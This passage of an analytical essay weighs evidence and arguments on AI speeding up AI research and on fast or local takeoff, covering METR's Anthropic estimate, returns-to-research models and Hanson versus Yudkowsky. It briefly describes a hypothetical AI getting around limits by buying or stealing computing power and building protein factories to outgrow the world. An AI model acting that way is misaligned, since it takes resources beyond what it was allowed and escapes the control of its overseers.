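Six weeks later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, seemed to say the opposite when he told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent gains. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and Kavukcuoglu credited the same factor for the faster schedule. But he did not claim that the process runs on its own. Google DeepMind was already practicing recursive self-improvement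 in October by the definition in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026), which includes AI systems that help scientists design, train and debug new models.

AI can also contribute a lot to progress without making it faster. If each year's advances take twice as much research as the last year's, a company has to double its research effort every year to keep the same pace. AI might supply most of that extra effort. Progress would then slow down without AI, but with it the company's results would only follow a steady trend. Releasing models more often doesn't necessarily mean faster progress either, since four models in five weeks may be versions of one piece of work. It's also possible that something changed in those six weeks, or that a chief executive gave a newspaper a more exciting description than his company had given in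 October.

### An outside estimate for Anthropic

The strongest evidence of acceleration comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out in November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 until then, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index:

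| How METR estimated the recent pace | Compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main statistical estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and thought that other causes had played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

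Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to keep information from competitors. METR was allowed to say where evidence was removed, and wrote that this evidence often had several plausible interpretations. The index consists of well-specified tasks, the kind agents do best. If Anthropic's models have improved less at judging research questions, the 1.9 figure overstates their progress towards replacing researchers.

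Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). A private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, if the increase is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model and set a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement,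 according to an Ars Technica report listed in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026).

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses METR's findings to put the acceleration due to AI at 1.7 times. Arithmetic gives about the same answer, since a pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is roughly 0.7. The estimate restates METR's judgement, so it shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence. It still surprised the forecasters, because three months earlier even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

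### How much faster the researchers must be

If AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). With illustrative numbers, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training computation. If algorithms normally account for 56% of it and the growth of computation doesn't change, algorithms have to improve 2.8 times as fast to double the total.
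2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour × experimental computation. If only labour increases, it has to increase by a factor of 2.8², or about 8.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate is about 10 times.

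She compares this to researchers who live through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of about 12 times. But people are poor judges of such gains. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that later tools did speed programmers up, and that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

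Cotra's answer depends heavily on the first number. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, the figure METR gets when it includes other developers' models, the first two steps give a labour gain of only about 3.

METR has since tried to measure such gains directly in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). People spent eight hours making a training program run faster, with help from either Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody in the test worked without AI, so the gain over unaided work could be much larger. But again, a computer could score the task.

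These results are compatible with the agents' failures in the research tests, because an agent that can't choose a good question may still do most of the work once a person has chosen one. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company as saying, "We see perspiration becoming increasingly automated." Anthropic thinks most progress between big changes such as the transformer consists of incremental work, and it isn't sure whether today's methods can give a model good research judgement.

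If METR is right, improvements in AI are now feeding back strongly into AI research, and one kind of model is speeding up programming, data work and experiments at the same time. That breadth fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. But the acceleration looks much more like Hanson's picture of progress than like a machine improving itself in a basement, because it comes from many small improvements at a large company with thousands of employees and enormous computing resources, and people still direct the work.

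## What follows for a fast takeoff

AI could speed up AI research a great deal even if minds have no general capacity. Before we can say what the dispute about intelligence means for a takeoff, we need to know whether the argument for an explosion depends on such a capacity.

### An explosion without intelligence

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued that it doesn't. He replaced intelligence with two narrower capacities, *G* and *H*, and made three assumptions:

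1. A system with more of *G* is better, at least in proportion, at creating systems that have *G*.
2. People can create a system with more of *G* than they have themselves.
3. A large enough increase in *G* brings an increase in *H*, some other capacity that people care about.

If all three are true, and nothing stops the machines from using their abilities, *G* grows explosively, and *H* grows with it. In Good's argument, *G* and *H* are both intelligence. Chalmers suggested that *G* might be programming ability and *H* some particular kind of reasoning.

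A lot depends on the words "in proportion". If each generation has 10% more of *G* than the one that built it, *G* has grown a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Chalmers found the first case plausible because a fairly small gap in design ability, between Alan Turing and an average person, had made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad answers that this is one example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

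If *G* is skill at AI research, it doesn't matter whether intelligent people make good designers, because *G* is the design skill itself. Hanson could still object that AI research is a bundle of skills, and so far agents have been much better at programming than at choosing what to study. But Muehlhauser argued against Hanson in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* that a bundle can serve as *G* if all its skills improve. He expected them to improve quickly because software runs fast and is easy to copy, and every copy can have the same goals. AI research also takes far fewer skills than running an economy. This reply assumes that AI can make every kind of improvement that matters, including better research judgement, and no system has yet shown that it can.

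The third assumption is easier to meet than it looks. Chalmers pointed out that a system with a lot of *G* doesn't need to have *H*, as long as it can build something that does. For example, an AI researcher that knows no medicine could train one that does. Since one training method has already produced models that handle law, programming and mathematics, *G* could plausibly raise many other abilities.

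But a model also needs something to learn from. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent can test a change to an AI system quickly, while advances in biology may have to wait for slow, expensive experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "narrow" capabilities, which help with AI research, from the "broad" ones that matter to the economy, and warns that the narrow ones could accelerate without the broad ones. So the argument for an explosion doesn't have to assume a general capacity, but without one, how far the explosion spreads depends on how fast machines can get knowledge in each field.

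### How many doublings a doubling buys

Chalmers's first assumption can be tested partly by measurement. Economists who study it use *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. "Quality" can mean, for example, how many AI workers a company can run on the same computers.

Suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as good supports twice as many AI researchers, and twice as many researchers get twice as much done, with no penalty for working in parallel. Then:

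1. Quality doubles when total effort has grown by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before.
2. The workforce is twice as large as it was for the previous doubling.
3. So each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before.

At *r* = 1.25, each doubling takes 1.74 times as much work and 0.87 times as long as the last. At *r* = 0.8, it takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long. If the first doubling takes six months, the difference soon becomes large:

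| Months needed | *r* = 1.25 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second doubling | 5.2 | 6 | 7.1 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.7 | 6 | 28.5 |
| All ten doublings | 35 | 60 | 148 |

If *r* stays above 1, quality in this model reaches infinity in a finite time, about 46 months in the first column. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this will happen. The model only has to describe part of the path well, before some limit takes over.

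In practice, researchers get in each other's way. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) allows for this with a second number, *p*, and makes each doubling take 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last. If researchers didn't slow each other down, *p* would be 1. Forethought's middle estimate is 0.3, at which doubling the number of researchers raises the pace by only 23%, partly because they share a fixed supply of computers. Progress still speeds up whenever *r* is above 1, but less sharply when *p* is lower. With *p* at 0.3 instead of 1, ten doublings at *r* = 1.25 would take 50 months instead of 35.

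In this calculation, the AI researchers become cheaper to run, so there are more of them, without needing to become more intelligent. Ord therefore calls it a "labour explosion". He thinks the calculation may understate what could happen, since AI could also work on making itself smarter. Hanson's view of intelligence is compatible with a labour explosion, as long as AI can already do the whole job.

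Large numbers may not make up for missing ability, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The simple model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

### What the estimates of *r* are worth

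Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the effort behind it has grown. Tadepalli estimates that AI systems become about 2.5 times as efficient each year and that research staff grows about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by that of the second gives an *r* of 1.07.

Such data are scarce. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* says that detailed records of software research over time are the exception, and turns to fields such as computer chess. Tadepalli's collection of published estimates includes these:

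| Source of the estimate | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision, adjusted by Forethought | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Mainly the cost of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Forethought also concluded in an earlier analysis that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

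Forethought's figure of 1.2 for *r* shows how much these estimates depend on judgement. Forethought started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It doubled this to 2.8 because better training produces more capable workers as well as more of them, then raised it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training. It cut the figure to 3 because a company with fixed computing power can't keep adding experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get bigger machines on which to try new methods. Finally, it cut the figure to 1.2 to allow for the easiest discoveries running out. Each step changed *r* by more than 0.2, the difference between the final figure and 1.

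Chan and colleagues give a reason to think that historical estimates are too high. Computing power grew rapidly over the same years, so some gains that seem to come from research may have depended on larger computers, as the transformer's did. On the other hand, many estimates leave out improvements made after the main training, and including them would raise *r*.

Tadepalli's model replaces *r* with two numbers. One measures whether AI labour becomes cheap fast enough, and the other whether AI takes over new kinds of research task fast enough. Both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, because if AI only gets cheaper, the tasks people still have to do limit progress, and if it only learns new tasks, the same computers have to spread their work over more of them. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for cost and 3.45 for new tasks, and draws the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Progress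 accelerates in 49% of the draws, which Tadepalli says is not the probability of an explosion. The share is 0% in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

The figure of 3.45 depends on an assumption close to the one Hanson rejects, so it is less secure than it looks. Tadepalli ranks research tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and assumes that a model can do every task up to some length and none beyond it. When that length doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human work. If AI's abilities are as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, a model might manage a month of programming but fail at a two-hour task that needs good judgement, and that task could hold up the rest of the research.

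### Computers and the length of a training run

An explosion driven by software alone would have to run on roughly the computers a company already owns. Whether this is possible depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this and got opposite answers from two models. In their basic model, researchers and computers are good substitutes, so a company with ten times as many researchers can get by on fewer or better-chosen experiments. Their other model assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems. In that model, researchers and computers are needed together, so more researchers are no use to a company that is short of computers.

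The second result would rule out an explosion from software alone if experiments have to keep growing. Chan and colleagues think the question is open, since researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests. Forethought is less worried about the largest experiments. If the experiments that matter are about as big as the largest training runs, companies have never been able to run more of them as their computing power grew, because the runs grew too, so a fixed number of large experiments would not be a new limit. AI researchers interviewed for the scenario *AI 2027* guessed that having a tenth of the computing power would slow them by only 40%, though such guesses are weak evidence.

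Time also limits growth. Ord shows that quality can't go to infinity in a finite time if each trip around the feedback loop takes a fixed period, however large the gain per trip. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the example with *r* = 1.25, the tenth doubling takes less than two months, so a company that needed a new training run for every doubling would already be improving more slowly than in the example. It could keep up for a while by improving a model it had already trained, or by using efficiency gains to shorten training runs. Growth could still be enormous with runs of a fixed length, since a tenfold gain every three months comes to ten thousandfold in a year.

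Cunningham and colleagues calculate that progress would keep accelerating without more people or computers if each additional point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on what engineers report, they roughly estimate that each point now adds about 9%, and they think this figure has been rising. A figure below 15% is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, because AI can make research faster without making it able to accelerate indefinitely on its own.

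### Yudkowsky and Thorstad on obstacles

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky based his case for high returns mainly on the record of evolution and on a machine's ability to redesign its own brain. He also argued that an intelligent machine would look for ways around whatever slowed it down. A pile of uranium can't remove the cadmium rod that slows its reaction, but a machine short of computing power might write more efficient software, buy time on other people's computers or steal it. This is a good reason not to assume that every shortage will last, but some are much harder to get around than others, such as the time it takes to get results from a five-year drug trial.

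Thorstad, the most systematic critic of this optimism, grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence exists and that machines might reach the human level, and disputes only that growth would then be fast and sustained. The first objection is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Another is that good ideas get harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014.

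Chips kept improving at the same pace despite falling returns to research, because companies spent vastly more on it. In an intelligence explosion, the improving AI would supply that extra effort itself. Falling returns would therefore rule out a fast takeoff only if *r* is below 1, and the estimates don't establish whether it is.

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck could stop the process, and that physical limits will eventually slow it. Chips already have parts only about ten atoms wide. Defenders mostly agree that limits exist but disagree about how far away they are. Forethought guesses that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient after AI has taken over AI research. Such a wide range suggests that Forethought has little idea where the limit is, but even the low end would leave room for about six years of progress at the recent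 rate.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for example in the Elo ratings of chess programs. Yudkowsky had described much the same possibility in 2013 as the "fizzle". But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Each extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33 million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Chalmers conceded that the explosion argument works for some scales of intelligence but not others. Thorstad can fairly ask the argument's defenders to choose a scale and explain why high scores on it bring power.

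Much of this criticism targets the very strong claim that machines will quickly become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. Thorstad compares it to a 1960 model that predicted the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, but the population still rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. Growth in AI could likewise accelerate for a year or two, level off and leave the world greatly changed. Thorstad accepts that weaker economic claims of this sort deserve serious consideration.

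### How one project could outgrow the world

Even strong returns don't imply that a single project would outpace everyone else. In his 2014 response to Bostrom's book, Hanson asked how a project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Everyone else is already innovating as hard as they can and looking for general methods that help. If better software makes it easier to write more software, it does so for the project's rivals too. The project could keep its discoveries secret so that others can't build on them, but it would lose the money it could have made by selling them.

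Hanson compared this to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming, and that it will be powerful and involve iron and coal. They might imagine a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Real industry needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places. In the passage that Muehlhauser reprinted, Hanson also noted that the project could grow by stealing, and likened the scenario to the plot of a super-villain comic.

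Some invented numbers illustrate what he is asking for. Suppose the world does 100 units of AI research a month, and a project that does one of those units becomes ten times as productive. It now does 10 units and its rivals do 99. Even if it reads everything they publish and reveals nothing, it has 109 units to build on and they have 99, a lead of 10%. But if the project had begun with 20 units, it would now do 200 and its rivals 80. It would have 280 units to build on, three and a half times as many as they have.

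The leading AI companies are much more like the second project. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI, which employs thousands of people, could run the equivalent of 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Its computers can produce about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and an AI system uses about 500,000 to do what a human researcher does in a working day. The estimate assumes that an AI system with an expert's research ability would cost no more to run than today's systems. A company with such a workforce would not have to hire, train or persuade anyone, and its workers could not leave for a competitor.

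Rivals with similar models and computers could do the same, however, so copying gives an advantage only to a company that is already ahead. Feedback affects how much that lead matters. With the same figures as before, a company that leads an otherwise identical rival by three months has software 1.4 times as good as the rival's after the first three months. By the tenth doubling, this ratio grows to 3.2 at *r* = 1.25 but shrinks to 1.07 at *r* = 0.8. Ord warns more generally that self-improvement could widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and so produce a single winner.

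Leaks make it harder for one project to pull far ahead. Employees change jobs, researchers publish, engineers can copy a training method, and a rival can train its own model on the answers of a commercial one. As Katja Grace argues in a passage quoted in *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, people share a great deal of information, whereas species share almost none of what made humans powerful. This weakens the comparison Hanson's critics often make with humans, who took over the world from other species.

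Secrecy also requires giving up less than Hanson supposed. A company can earn money from a discovery by selling the use of a model without revealing how it made the model. It can also use its best systems internally before anyone outside knows about them. This weakens the trade-off he described but doesn't remove it, because rivals can still learn from whatever the company sells.

An AI project would need more than software to outgrow the rest of the world. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the proteins to build tiny factories. AI has since become very good at predicting protein shapes, but no such factories have followed, so that step is not enough by itself. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models technological research as a combination of thinking and physical inputs, with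 an exponent of 0.7 on thinking. In that model, a thousand times as much thinking with the same laboratories and equipment would produce about 126 times as much research. The gain would be much smaller if thinking can't replace equipment as easily as the model assumes. A project that needed chips, power stations and laboratories would also have to trade with the world it was trying to outgrow.

These arguments are all about a *local* takeoff. If they succeed, they show that many projects would advance together, which could still happen quickly. Hanson himself expects very fast growth.

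### Four cases

How a takeoff unfolds therefore depends most on whether there is a general capacity to raise and whether feedback in AI software research is strong enough to sustain acceleration, which means roughly an *r* above 1.

| General capacity? | Feedback | Speed | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Strong | Fastest; perhaps days, perhaps a year or two | Most likely to be local, since one discovery could improve almost everything |
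| Yes | Weak | A jump after each big discovery, then a slowdown | One project leads until others copy the discovery |
| No | Strong | Fast, probably over a year or more, once AI can do nearly all research tasks | Shared among the few companies with the most computers, unless one keeps a growing lead secret |
| No | Weak | Gradual, at the pace of new computers and human effort | Widely shared |

The first row describes Yudkowsky's scenario. Even in that scenario, a small team would stay ahead only if its discovery worked on modest computers. If it needed enormous ones, as the transformer did, a large company would gain most. Hanson's forecast doesn't fit neatly into any row, because he expects strong feedback across the whole economy but not inside one project.

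The two rows with strong feedback differ less in speed than one might expect, because a labour explosion can be fast without any general capacity. General capacity matters more for whether a takeoff is local. If one discovery can improve nearly everything, a single team might make it and keep it secret. Thousands of separate improvements are much harder to make in one place, and some are bound to leak.

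### What recent forecasts assume

Forethought gives about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about 20% for more than ten years. It thinks compressing thirty years into one would require a radically new approach to AI. The forecast starts after a company has replaced each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. It also assumes computing power stays fixed and nobody stops to check whether the new systems are safe.

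Much of the speed in this forecast comes from an initial jump at the moment of automation. Forethought's middle estimate is that software progress would immediately become eight times as fast. Forethought attributes half of AI progress to software, so a year of software progress at that speed would equal four years of overall AI progress, even without further acceleration. The estimate draws partly on a survey of just five researchers.

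Chan and colleagues calculate that, if AI fully automated AI research, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about 17 months, assuming that *r* stays at about 1.4 and no other bottleneck appears. Their figures imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is strange because some of them will duplicate each other's work. With the same *r* and Forethought's value of 0.3 for *p*, the tenfold rise would take about six years.

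All these timelines start when AI can do the research without people, and that date is a forecast too. Chan and colleagues expect AI to do most AI research within a few years and think full automation in that time is a serious possibility. They cite a tentative extrapolation in which AI can handle months-long research projects by mid-2028. It assumes that the length of tasks AI can complete will keep doubling about every three months, and that systems that succeed on test tasks will also succeed on real research.
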